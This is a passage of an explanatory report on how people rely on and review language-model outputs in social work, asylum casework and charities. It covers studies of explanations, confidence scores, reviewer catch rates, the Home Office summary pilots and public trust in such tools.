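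The participants in the experiment were not professional fact-checkers, and the model, GPT-3.5, is out of date. A current model would get more of the claims right, so its explanations would mislead people less often. But nothing in the experiment suggests that people would be better at spotting the remaining errors.

Later experiments mostly found similar results. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations improved appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points overall, but people overrode wrong advice no more often with them (37.7%) than without them (40.0%). In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations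 with examples were less likely to keep a correct first judgement than people who saw no explanation.

Schemmer and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews. For half the participants, they highlighted the words that had influenced the software's verdict. Highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance fell only from 72% to 69%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Participants' stated trust in the software hardly differed between the groups, so asking about trust would have missed the change in behaviour. Still, the software was right on only half of the reviews shown, and people were no more accurate with it than they had been alone.

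A language model can write a plausible case for almost any verdict, which helps explain why its explanations are so persuasive. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 explain a separate AI model's predictions about people's income or risk of reoffending. GPT-4 had no information about how that model worked and was told to say how each detail about a person might support the prediction. Showing people all of this analysis didn't significantly improve their decisions. Li and colleagues then chose which analyses to show, using data on how people had reacted to earlier ones. People who saw the selection relied less on wrong predictions and made more accurate decisions. A charity would need a lot of data on its own staff's decisions to do the same.

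### Evidence that people can check

An explanation is more useful if it would look different when the answer is wrong. A back-translation often reveals an error because a mistranslated dose, for example, may come back as a different dose. A source passage can also reveal an error if it fails to support the answer. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

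People who check evidence seem to trust the software less. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used the evidence in their decisions reported less reliance on the system, while those who used its explanations reported more. Checking evidence may make people more sceptical, or people who are already sceptical may check more. Reported reliance explained only about 18% of the variation in how often participants followed the system's advice, so asking staff how much they rely on a system is a poor substitute for observing what they do.

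Si and colleagues tried two ways of making explanations safer. They showed people arguments for and against each claim, or the explanation together with the Wikipedia passages. Both reduced over-reliance, but neither made people more accurate than the passages alone. The safest option was also the slowest, and a caseworker with a client in front of her may not have two and a half minutes for every answer. It makes sense to save this kind of checking for answers where a mistake would do serious harm.

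Professional fact-checkers want evidence that lets them repeat the verification themselves. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents and asked each to talk through a recent claim. They wanted explanations that trace how the model reached its verdict, cite specific evidence, and point out uncertainty and missing information. For a claim that unemployment has doubled, for example, a useful explanation would give both figures, their dates and sources, and the calculation, and would say if the latest figures were missing. The fact-checker could then confirm the verdict independently. A model's account of its own reasoning is less dependable, because it may be a justification written after the fact.

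Ten interviews can show what professionals want, but not whether it would make them more accurate. Professionals may also respond differently from the online workers in most experiments. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which written explanations helped members of the public identify false information but did not help journalists. They also cite an evaluation in which journalists judged only 58% of the evidence sentences a tool retrieved to be relevant, and showing fact-checkers evidence of that quality would mostly give them more to read.

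### Confidence scores

A confidence score estimates how likely an output is to be right. It helps only if outputs with high scores are right more often and the most serious errors get low scores. The translation labels met the first condition well enough to improve decisions on average, but failed on most of the dangerous sentences. Gosciak and colleagues warn that confidence scores may also do little to improve accuracy if people and language models tend to make the same mistakes. For example, a caseworker who misunderstands an income rule will see no reason to doubt a chatbot that makes the same mistake with high confidence.

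Confidence scores may work better when they are used to set how much help the software shows. Schemmer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which ordinary explanations made people's reliance on the software less appropriate, while explanations that varied with the software's confidence made it more appropriate.

A system's score can mislead the people who use it. If crisis line software gives a message a score of 0.9, a counsellor may think there is a 90% chance that the texter is in danger. The charity could instead check messages the software flagged in the past and tell her, for example, that about 15 in every 100 came from someone in danger. It would have to repeat this check for each service, because a smaller share of flags will be correct where fewer people are in danger.

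## What human review catches and what it misses

Many deployers of language technology treat review by practitioners as their main safeguard against wrong outputs. Practitioners who know that a system makes mistakes still have to spot each one. How well their review protects people depends on their working conditions and on the share of errors they catch.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs something to check an output against. The social worker who visited Dana has her own memory of the visit, and perhaps a recording. An asylum caseworker who takes over a claim after a colleague's interview has only the transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

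She also needs enough time for the comparison. Social media moderators with hundreds of posts to get through each day had very little.

Reviewers need skill because many errors look plausible, as Tessa's dieting advice did. That skill also has to match the kind of error. A nurse's medical training, for example, won't help her correct a translation into Twi.

A reviewer who finds a mistake must be free to act on it. If every override needs a form and a manager's signature, or if she can meet her targets only by accepting most drafts, she may let doubtful ones through.

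Finally, a caseworker needs a reason to expect errors. People tend to trust a computer's output too much, which researchers call automation bias. After reading 50 accurate summaries in a row, she will probably read the next one less carefully, unless she knows how often the tool goes wrong and what its mistakes look like.

### How many errors get through

If a share e of outputs is flawed, and reviewers catch a share d of the flawed ones, then a share e(1 − d) remains flawed after review. Suppose software writes 1,000 summaries and 9% of them are flawed, the rate the Home Office found in its pilot. If reviewers catch two thirds of those 90, they correct 60 and miss 30. The two thirds is an assumption, because the Home Office didn't measure how many flawed summaries its caseworkers would catch.

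Better software helps less if reviewers relax as errors become rarer.

| | Flawed summaries per 1,000 | Share caught | Flawed after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 90 | Two thirds | 30 |
| Better software, equally careful review | 30 | Two thirds | 10 |
| Better software, less careful review | 30 | One third | 20 |
| Better software, no real review | 30 | None | 30 |

An average catch rate also doesn't show which kinds of errors reviewers miss. Suppose 50 of the original 90 flawed summaries contain something invented and 40 leave out something important. Reviewers might catch 45 of the inventions, because these look wrong to anyone who was present, but only 15 of the omissions. They would still catch two thirds of the flawed summaries, but 25 of the 30 they missed would have omissions.

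Reviewers can also make good summaries worse. If they spoil 1% of the 910 sound ones, for example by deleting a remark they have forgotten, they add about nine flawed summaries to the 30 they missed.

A deployer can't work out the catch rate by counting corrections. If reviewers correct 60 summaries in 1,000, they may have found all of the flawed ones, or only a third of 180.

A second reviewer makes it possible to estimate how many flawed summaries reviewers miss. Suppose two people separately check the same 1,000 summaries, and each finds 60 flawed ones, 40 of which are the same. The second person found 40 of the first person's 60, so her catch rate is about two thirds. If her own 60 are two thirds of the total, there are about 90 flawed summaries. The pair found 80 between them, so they missed about ten. This calculation assumes that an error one person misses is no harder than average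 for the other to spot. In practice, both will tend to catch the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, so the true total is probably higher. A deployer could avoid this problem by putting known errors into old cases and counting how many its staff find.

### Social workers checking their own records

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how AI affects society, published a study of AI transcription tools in social work in February 2026. Its researchers did their interviews in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a legal advice organisation for adult social care. Oliver Bruff, one of the institute's researchers, describes the study in a webinar transcript, CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* Most of the 39 interviews were with social workers who had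 used the tools, and the rest were with council managers and experts from industry and universities.

Most of the social workers liked the tools. Some said the tools saved them several hours a week, and a few said they could work normal hours for the first time in years.

The social workers differed widely in how they checked the documents. Some went through each one line by line and saved no time. Others spent about two minutes reading each one for glaring errors, then pasted it into the council's system. A council could truthfully say in both cases that a social worker reviews every record.

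Some of this checking worked. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that one tool recorded signs of suicidal thinking in a client who had never mentioned any. The social worker removed the passage before it reached the file, and said it could have had implications later on if she hadn't checked. Another interviewee had seen a child's file with wrong names and a passage about somebody's cat, because a colleague hadn't proofread the draft properly. These slips did little harm in themselves, but a reviewer who reads too quickly to notice them is also unlikely to notice that "hasn't slept since March" has become "some tiredness".

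Nobody in the study reported leaving an AI error in their own records, but several had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' records. Both reports can be sincere, because people remember the errors they caught but can't count the ones they missed. Any survey that asks practitioners how well they check will therefore tend to overestimate how well they do it. The interviews can't show how many care records contain errors. Bruff says nobody currently knows, partly because councils tend to evaluate the tools by how much time they save.

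The social workers accepted full responsibility for what the tools wrote, including mistakes they had little chance of finding. Imogen Parker, an associate director at the institute, points out that a slight but persistent gender bias, of the kind LSE found in care summaries, is harder to spot than a false statement. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026) also warns that a missed error could have professional consequences for the social worker. Bruff says it is unclear whether the social worker, her employer or the company that built the model would be accountable if such an error led to a wrong decision about someone's care.

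Pressure to save money can take away the time needed for checking. One manager wanted to test whether the tools would let social workers make two home visits a day instead of one. A council that did this would use the saved time for visits, leaving none of it for checking the drafts. By contrast, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, told the CELCIS webinar that his council had not used the saved time to give staff more cases. Parker argues that councils should protect time for review and count it as a cost of the tool.

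Morgan's council also requires staff to edit every note, and asks managers to check that records are personal to the family and don't read as though AI wrote them. Managers can catch generic wording this way, but a record can sound personal and still be wrong. They also can't see when a fact is missing, because they weren't at the meeting.

An error that reviewers miss may reach people far removed from the original conversation. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning that social workers' use of these tools is affecting the integrity of written documents and poses significant risks for family justice. A judge who relies on a social worker's report is even less likely than the manager to see what it leaves out.

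### The asylum pilots

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, decides asylum claims. In 2024 it tested two tools with its caseworkers. Asylum Case Summarisation uses a large language model to summarise the transcript of a claimant's interview. Asylum Policy Search is a chat tool that finds and summarises the government's information about conditions in the claimant's country. Each pilot compared caseworkers who had the tool with a group who did not.

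| | Interview summaries | Country information |
|---|---|---|
| When | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Comparison group | 15 each time | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The Home Office also had reviewers check the quality of a sample of decisions from each group. They upheld a similar proportion in both groups, and none of their reasons for faulting a decision concerned the tools. From this the Home Office concluded that the tools had made decisions neither better nor worse.

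For the summaries, that conclusion is narrower than it seems, because technical specialists read every summary before any caseworker saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had information missing. Those cases went ahead without a summary. Caseworkers saw only approved summaries, so it's unsurprising that their decisions didn't suffer. In the arithmetic above, the pilot gives an estimate of e but no information about d. Screening the summaries was a sensible way to protect the claimants in the pilot, but the Home Office would have needed a separate test, perhaps with closed cases, to learn whether caseworkers notice a bad summary.

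The evidence on over-reliance is weaker still. The Home Office interviewed 11 users of the summaries, and none felt that a summary had influenced or could influence their decision, because the summaries did not replace any stage of the process. But people are poor judges of how much they rely on a tool, just as caseworkers in the Los Angeles trial misjudged their chatbot's accuracy.

Only 26 people answered the survey after the first phase. Six caseworkers (23% of respondents) were not fully confident in the summaries, and just 42% of respondents thought the summary gave them the right amount of information. Only six people replied in the second phase, and the Home Office left their answers out.

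The summaries also had no references to the transcript. The designers left references out of the pilot to keep the software simple, and some users said they saved little time as a result. Without references, a caseworker who doubts one sentence may have to search 50 pages to check it.

The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the comparison group's review time per transcript, so that group must have taken about 72 minutes and the test group about 49. The difference may be harmless, since users said that the summary refreshed their memory and showed them what the claim was about, which could make the same transcript quicker to read. But they may also have read less of it. The pilot's data can't separate these two effects, because caseworkers logged their own times and nobody reported which pages they had read.

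### From the pilots to daily use

All caseworkers received the search tool in July 2025, and the summaries followed in April 2026. Both run on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing from the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London.

That April, an MP asked how the Home Office would keep inaccurate summaries from reaching caseworkers. The minister replied in a written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), that the tool cannot decide a claim and that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide. Quality checks cover whether staff considered every document, and the Home Office was setting up a way for staff to report errors. The answer doesn't mention specialists reading each summary first, as they did in the pilot. If they no longer do, caseworkers now receive the kind of summary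 that was removed during the pilot. An earlier answer, also headed *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), takes the tool's error rate from the pilot and says that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had agreed the methods.

The government's defence is partly reasonable, because a caseworker who reads the whole transcript carefully can reach the right decision despite a bad summary, even if she never notices that it was bad. But Alsherif and Deen say that caseworkers don't have to check the tools' output against the source. Both statements can be true, because a caseworker could read the summary, then read the transcript as the rules require, without comparing the two. Having read the summary first, she may look for the points it mentioned and skim past those it left out.

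The error rate may also be higher than it was in the pilot. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the Home Office checked 203 summaries and 45 (22%) failed. At that rate, about 222 of every 1,000 summaries would fail, and caseworkers who caught two thirds of those would miss about 74. The checkers' form is unpublished, so the public can't tell how serious the failures were or whether the pilot's specialists would have rejected the same summaries.

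In March 2026, a month before the summaries went live, the Open Rights Group published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion it had commissioned from the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. They accept that there is no problem if a caseworker properly considers all the source material and uses the summary only as an aid, but they doubt that this happens. They argue that if a caseworker has to go through everything anyway to check that a summary is right, it is hard to see where the savings come from. They found no public guidance that tells caseworkers to consider all the source material. They want software that makes caseworkers open the source and records that they did.

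The opinion is firmer about what claimants should be told. The Home Office doesn't tell them that it uses the tool and doesn't show them the summary. The barristers consider that claimants have a right to both, and that failing to tell them is likely to be unlawful. Alsherif and Deen overstate the opinion when they say it finds the tools themselves likely to be unlawful. Most of its other conclusions are about risks, and the barristers had only public information. The barristers also seem to have misread the quality review as a simple comparison of outcomes, whereas the Home Office describes the system behind it as a record of quality assessments. But they are right that the important test is whether a summary includes the facts that matter to the claim, and the Home Office hasn't published what its specialists counted as accurate.

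Showing claimants the summary would add a reviewer who knows the story better than anyone at the Home Office. The man whose "mother's brother" became "my brother" would see the mistake at once. Patients already catch errors of this kind. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* describes a case in which an AI tool recorded that a patient had demyelination, a serious nerve condition, when the scan had found none. The Home Office would have to translate the summary for many claimants, which takes time and can introduce new errors. The Home Office's reason for not telling claimants about the tool is that it is an additional aid and caseworkers must still review the full transcript.

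### Evidence from other kinds of review

Neither the social work study nor the asylum pilots measured how often reviewers caught the software's errors. Research on other kinds of decisions provides some evidence about when people notice that software is wrong.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), which studied a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which calls to investigate, with the help of a score that software calculates from public records. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. The researchers calculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff did.

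Call workers were less likely to follow the software when it showed a wrong score, even where overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. Nobody had warned them about the fault. They did take the scores into account, since their decisions had changed when the county introduced the software. They had most of what a reviewer needs, because they had heard the caller's account, could look at the family's records themselves and had made such decisions before the software existed.

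This evidence comes from real work with families, which makes it more convincing than an online experiment. But it comes from only one county, and workers who are less likely to follow a wrong score will still follow some. A score is also easier to question than a summary. The call worker can form her own view of the risk and see that the score doesn't fit, while a caseworker who begins with a summary gets her first view of the case from the software.

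Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments on a much wider range of tasks. The experiments compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to fall short when the AI was better.

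The result's implications for a deployer depend on the alternative to using the tool. A charity whose advisers currently work without a tool can expect some improvement from adding one, but it shouldn't expect them to correct most of the tool's errors, particularly on questions the tool answers better than they would. There will be more such questions as language models improve.

The experiments date from before mid-2023. Most involved choosing an answer, such as whether a review was fake, and few involved checking a long text. They also measured average performance, so a reviewer who spoils a few trivial answers but stops a disastrous one could still lower the average. A service whose main concern is avoiding rare disasters may therefore have good reason to keep a reviewer who lowers its average.

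People can also change their judgement to fit the software without noticing. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 annotators label texts in tasks where more than one label could be reasonable. The annotators produced over 7,000 labels, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but made them more confident and strongly affected which labels they chose.

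When the researchers then used the assisted labels to evaluate a model, it scored higher. Suppose software marks 100 borderline messages as urgent. Counsellors who read them without help agree on 60, while counsellors who see the software's verdict first agree on 80. If the charity treats the counsellors' verdicts as correct, the software's accuracy appears to rise from 60% to 80%, even though the software hasn't changed.

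The labels were matters of opinion, so a shift isn't always a mistake. The annotators were also online workers, who had less reason to resist than a counsellor helping a person at risk. But many judgements in social work are just as subjective, such as whether a parent sounded hostile or a home seemed chaotic. A council that judges its tool by how many drafts staff approve is partly measuring how persuasive the drafts are. It would learn more by having some staff write their own notes of a visit before seeing the draft.

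### The argument against relying on oversight rules

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that a promise of human review can do harm. He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government software. He says research suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. The policies nevertheless make agencies and the public feel safe, so governments adopt flawed tools they might otherwise reject. When something goes wrong, the person who was supposed to be watching gets the blame instead of the agency and its supplier.

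When the Auditor General criticised Ontario's approval of error-prone medical scribes, officials pointed to the rule that doctors must review the notes and said that they had no reports of harm to patients, according to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*. The lack of reports is weak reassurance, because doctors can't report errors they miss. Similarly, when Parliament asked how the Home Office would keep bad summaries away from caseworkers, the Home Office replied mainly that caseworkers must read everything.

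Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt a tool, that using it is appropriate and that evidence supports the kind of oversight they plan. The public should then be able to examine that case and approve or reject it. This puts the burden on the institution that chose the tool, though Green doesn't propose removing the reviewers. The information commissioner in Victoria, Australia, also acted at the institutional level, banning generative AI in child protection after a worker used ChatGPT to draft documents and it described a doll used for sexual purposes as an "age-appropriate toy" (Sleep, Maitra and colleagues, 2025, *AI is being used in social services*). A ban prevents such errors more reliably than a reminder to check, but it also gives up the time that British social workers say these tools save them.

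People do catch errors. The call workers in Allegheny County resisted many wrong scores, and the social worker who deleted the false report of suicidal thinking may have spared her client a lot of trouble. These cases are a strong argument against removing the reviewer, but a weaker answer to Green's main complaint. The call workers had conditions that many reviewers lack, so an agency can't assume that its own staff will do as well.

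Another reply is that records written without AI also contain mistakes, as doctors' own notes do. Parker accepts that a carefully used tool may produce records at least as good as those of an overstretched social worker. If 5% of a council's notes written without AI had serious flaws, a tool that reduced this to 3% after review would be an improvement, even if the review was imperfect. Councils would have to measure both rates to make this argument, and few seem to have done so.

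Delaying a useful tool also harms people. At the end of September 2025, 80,841 people were waiting for a first decision on an asylum claim in the UK. If a tool safely saves 23 minutes a case, holding it back for a long public review makes some of them wait longer. But testing the reviewers needn't take long. If caseworkers catch about two thirds of bad summaries, the Home Office could estimate that rate to within ten percentage points by testing them on about 85 closed cases whose summaries have known errors.

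## How affected people come to accept or reject a system

An asylum caseworker who doubts a summary can check it against the interview transcript, while the claimant may not know that the summary exists. Like the claimant, many affected people seldom choose the system or see its output, and they usually know only their own case.

People can learn little about a system from their own case. Suppose one council's software leaves serious errors in 3% of its care records and another's in 20%. Four in five of the second council's clients would still have sound records, and the rest might never read theirs. A client who loses support can't easily tell whether the software, the social worker or the rules caused the loss.

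People affected by a system judge what they can see, which is the institution, the person in front of them and the process. Procedural fairness is researchers' term for people's sense that they were heard and respected, whatever the decision. Deployers don't need people to judge the process fair before they go ahead. As Amrute, Caplan and colleagues point out in *Trust Issues*, an AI system often needs to prove useful only to the institution that deploys it, not trustworthy to the people whose lives it affects.

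### Trust in rules and auditors

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that the public are subject to AI rather than users of it. Theories of trust usually assume that a person forms a belief about another party, decides whether to accept the risk of depending on it, and then acts. Knowles and Richards think that a member of the public can't properly complete any of these steps. She lacks the expertise to judge the software, and often doesn't know that she is dealing with any. She can't estimate the risk. She also can't decline, so the supplier loses nothing if she distrusts it. A benefits claimant, for example, can't take her claim to a rival office the way a customer can change banks.

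People already cope with this problem elsewhere. Patients rarely check a surgeon's qualifications, because they assume that somebody would have stopped an incompetent one from operating. Knowles and Richards take their account of this kind of trust from the sociologist Anthony Giddens. Applied to AI, it has three requirements:

- People need signs that they can interpret, as a white coat identifies a doctor. A certificate could do this for software if suppliers could get one only by passing a real audit.
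- People need to see that the rules matter, which means seeing an authority punish those who break them.
- Somebody needs the power to enforce the rules, with checks on that power so that the public doesn't have to rely on one official's goodwill.

Suppliers would document how they built and tested each system, in a form that outside auditors could use. The auditors' decisions would build up into something like case law. The public would not need to read the documents, as long as they knew that competent people did and that those people could ban a system that failed.

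Knowles and Richards argue that an authority can gain trust by announcing that it has withdrawn a harmful system, because the announcement shows that the controls work. The withdrawal of the Tessa chatbot showed this only partly, because the public warnings came from outsiders, not an inspector. Knowles and Richards also expect that explaining to the public how a model works would reduce trust, because it implies that ordinary people must check the model themselves.

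The paper is theoretical and tests neither claim. Its argument is most convincing for faults that appear only when many cases are compared. An auditor with thousands of care summaries could find a bias against women that no single client could detect. The argument is weaker for mistakes about one person's life. No auditor could spot a wrongly recorded relative in an asylum interview, so the applicant would still need to see the record. Knowles and Richards partly allow for this, since they want people to be able to challenge AI and expect lawsuits to help establish the norms.

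The argument also depends on people trusting the authority that does the auditing. Amrute and colleagues cite a survey of 30 countries in which, on average, only about 30% of people trusted their national government. They argue that trust has moved to communities and personal networks instead of disappearing. A government seal on a translation app might reassure one person but alarm a refugee who has learnt to fear governments.

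### A care assessment with and without review

The best evidence on how people judge a particular process comes from a survey experiment about social care. In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,102 carers in England, recruited through an online panel, after excluding 25 who failed an attention check. About half cared for someone who had been through a needs assessment, the meeting a council uses to work out what support a person needs. One in ten had been through an assessment themselves.

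All the carers read about Alex, who has a chronic health condition and trouble getting around. A social worker visits Alex at home and asks questions for about an hour, during which Alex becomes tearful. Each carer then read one of three versions, chosen at random. In the first, the social worker types notes during the conversation, reviews them and uses them to decide what Alex needs. In the second, the social worker records the conversation, AI summarises it, and the social worker checks the summary and corrects it where necessary before deciding. In the third, the social worker relies on the AI summary without checking it.

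The carers then rated nine statements about the process. The table gives the average ratings, where 5 is the most favourable and 3 is neutral.

| The process | Typed notes | AI notes, reviewed | AI notes, not reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Alex express themselves | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Gave enough information for a fair decision | 3.66 | 3.69 | 2.86 |
| Respected privacy and confidentiality | 3.96 | 3.38 | 3.01 |
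| Treated Alex as a person, not just a case | 3.85 | 3.49 | 2.76 |
| Aimed to understand Alex's situation fully | 3.87 | 3.69 | 2.95 |
| Gave Alex enough control | 3.36 | 3.14 | 2.37 |
| Collected only the minimum information | 3.54 | 3.28 | 3.33 |
| Was transparent | 3.63 | 3.65 | 2.78 |
| Was impartial | 3.94 | 3.79 | 3.21 |

On six of the nine statements, reviewed AI notes did not differ significantly from typed notes. Unreviewed AI notes were rated much lower, with five ratings below neutral. Review therefore made the process seem much fairer.

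Reviewed AI notes still scored lower than typed ones on privacy, on treating Alex as a person and on collecting only the minimum information. Review closed about two thirds of the gap on treating Alex as a person, but only about two fifths of the gap on privacy. The smaller effect on privacy makes sense, because correcting a summary doesn't limit who can listen to the recording.

The privacy result may have more to do with recording than with AI. In both AI versions the social worker makes an audio recording, with no mention of asking Alex first, while typed notes involve no recording. The experiment can't separate people's dislike of recordings from their dislike of AI, so a council shouldn't assume that its clients object to the software itself. Some might accept it if the social worker asked permission and told them when the council would delete the audio.

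Other ratings seem to reflect general approval or disapproval. The conversation with Alex is the same in every version, yet carers thought Alex had less chance to speak if the social worker later skipped the check. They also found the reviewed version far more transparent than the unreviewed one, although neither mentions telling Alex how the notes are made. The survey is therefore strong evidence that people disapprove of unreviewed notes, but weaker evidence about which parts of fairness a review restores. The survey could also have missed small differences. Reviewed notes scored 0.18 points below typed ones on understanding Alex's situation, which is close to the smallest gap that groups of this size could reliably detect.

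The researchers told the carers that the notes had been reviewed, but a real client has to rely on the council's assurance. The quick skim that some social workers described to the Ada Lovelace Institute is closer to the third version than the second. The ratings for reviewed notes therefore apply only where staff actually check them.

The carers also wrote comments, which Meers and colleagues sorted into four attitudes without counting how many people held each. Enthusiasts hoped that the social worker would look at the client more and the laptop less, but even they wanted a person to stay involved. Cautious adopters would accept the tool on condition that the social worker made the decision and the client gave consent, received a copy of the summary and had a chance to correct it. Pragmatists doubted that software could pick up the nuances of a conversation but thought its use inevitable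 because social care is so short of money. The resistant group thought that AI would miss tone and distress and was therefore unsuitable for social care, however well it worked elsewhere. If a council measured only whether clients went along with the tool, it couldn't distinguish pragmatists from enthusiasts.

The survey has other limits. It recruited the carers from an online panel, so it probably missed people who avoid computers. Most of the carers were also imagining somebody else's assessment. Someone whose own care depends on the result might worry more about privacy, or mainly want the decision sooner.

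### Applicants who have dealt with real caseworkers

Benefit applicants' experiences with officials affect whether they want software to take over. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people who had applied for SNAP, the American food benefit, and been rejected at least once. The applicants read a sample rejection letter and questioned a prototype chatbot that the researchers had built from OpenAI's GPT-4o and an official policy manual.

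Some applicants feared losing an advocate. One man had no lease to prove his housing costs, and his caseworker had suggested another way to prove them. Another applicant valued talking to someone who would listen, and said an online system would only judge people against its parameters. A third worried that AI would interpret the rules more strictly and turn more people down. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, these applicants doubted the software's benevolence more than its ability.

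Others had reasons to prefer software. One applicant, who said a caseworker had lied in their file by recording an income of tens of thousands of dollars, expected AI to be neutral. Some liked the idea of asking as many questions as they wanted without feeling watched or taking up anybody's time, which matters for a benefit that many people are ashamed to claim. But AI may not be neutral, since language models have shown bias against people who write in African American English.

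Trust also depended on who would run the chatbot. One applicant would have felt more comfortable with a university or a local food bank running it than with the state or federal government. Another looked for a government web address. The second applicant would also have hesitated to give the chatbot a case number, despite regularly emailing caseworkers the same kind of information.

Half of the applicants accepted the chatbot's answers without wanting to check them, although the researchers had warned them that it could be wrong. Others said they would look for the official website or phone the benefits office. Several wanted the chatbot to show where an answer came from, and one wanted it to cite the exact regulation. These requests are compatible with Knowles and Richards's objection to explaining the model's inner workings, because the applicants wanted the reasons for a decision so that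 they could appeal or apply again. An auditor's certificate wouldn't give them those reasons.

Ten interviews can show what kinds of hopes and fears people have, but not how common they are. These applicants were also unusually well placed to use a chatbot. The researchers found them through a Reddit forum, nine of the ten had a university or professional degree, and they rated their own digital skills highly. None of them had a real claim that depended on the chatbot's answers.

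### Trust that passes through a peer worker

In some services, most of the help comes from the relationship with the worker. Collaborative Support Programs of New Jersey employs peer specialists, who have lived with mental health problems or addiction, to support others with similar problems. For *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 16 of its peer specialists and 10 people who use its services. They showed participants unfinished comic strips of how a language model might recommend activities, local services and benefits, and asked what opportunities and risks they saw and how to reduce the risks.

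Many participants expected service users to trust the tool if they trusted the person who introduced it. A peer specialist could show someone how it works, admit what it does badly and try it out with them. One participant compared this to teaching other skills, where seeing somebody else go first makes it feel safer.

Distrust can also spread from the model to the peer specialist. If the model gives ridiculous advice, the service user may blame the person who passed it on. Participants imagined it recommending a service in a town with no bus, or eight hours' sleep to someone who doesn't know where she will sleep that night. A doctor who passes on bad advice still has her qualifications, but peer specialists rely on their own experience and the service user's belief that they understand, so they have more to lose.

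Some also feared that the tool would damage the relationship even when its advice was good. One peer specialist described a worker typing into a computer to find out what a man might need instead of listening to what he says he needs. Participants suggested using the tool only between meetings, or only after the person has told their story.

This evidence comes from people imagining a tool, and the predictions about trust come mostly from the peer specialists. None of the ten service users had used generative AI in peer support, and half had never used it anywhere. The researchers also recruited them through peer specialists, so people who distrust their peer specialist were unlikely to take part. The idea that people's trust in a tool depends on their trust in the worker is plausible and fits what the SNAP applicants said about good caseworkers, but nobody has yet measured this in a live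 service.

The service users themselves raised concerns about data. One would accept short-term storage but thought more than a year was too long. Another wanted only the centre or their own peer specialist to see the information. These are reasonable concerns for people who may have to disclose a criminal record or their immigration status to get help. Participants wanted people to be able to refuse the tool altogether, allow it for some tasks or change their minds later.

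### When an organisation goes beyond what people agreed to

Crisis Text Line, the charity that uses software to order its queue of texters, lost public trust by giving anonymised data from their conversations to Loris.ai, a company that made customer service software. The BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* reports that Loris used the data to help customer service staff understand sentiment in chats. In a blog post quoted by Truth or Fiction, the charity said it was the majority shareholder in Loris and shared a founder and chief executive with it. The charity presented the company as a new way to fund non-profits, and asked why a charity should sell T-shirts when it could sell what it does best.

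A former volunteer started a petition against the data sharing in 2021, according to INTO, but the agreement stayed in place. Politico reported on it in late January 2022. On 31 January, Brendan Carr, a member of the US communications regulator, wrote to the chief executives of both organisations asking them to stop, citing concerns about consent and about whether someone could link the data to individuals (Carr, 2022). The charity ended the agreement the same day.

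In its defence, Crisis Text Line said that it had handled the data securely and removed personal details. Silicon Republic reports that texters had also seen a privacy document that covered data sharing. Trujillo (2025), the chief executive to whom Carr had written, later added that the charity had been open about the aims of the relationship, had required Loris to return or delete the data, and had made no money from it.

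These points answer some of the criticism. Removing names lowers the risk to texters, although researchers have sometimes traced anonymised records back to individuals. Openness about the aims is also a partial defence, but a person thinking about suicide is unlikely to have read the charity's blog or to study a privacy document before asking for help. She may reasonably assume that the charity will use her messages only to help her and perhaps others in crisis. The privacy group EPIC (2022) argued that commercial use of such conversations crosses an ethical line however carefully the charity cleans the data. If that is right, better anonymisation would not have made the use acceptable, and neither does the fact that the venture earned the charity nothing.

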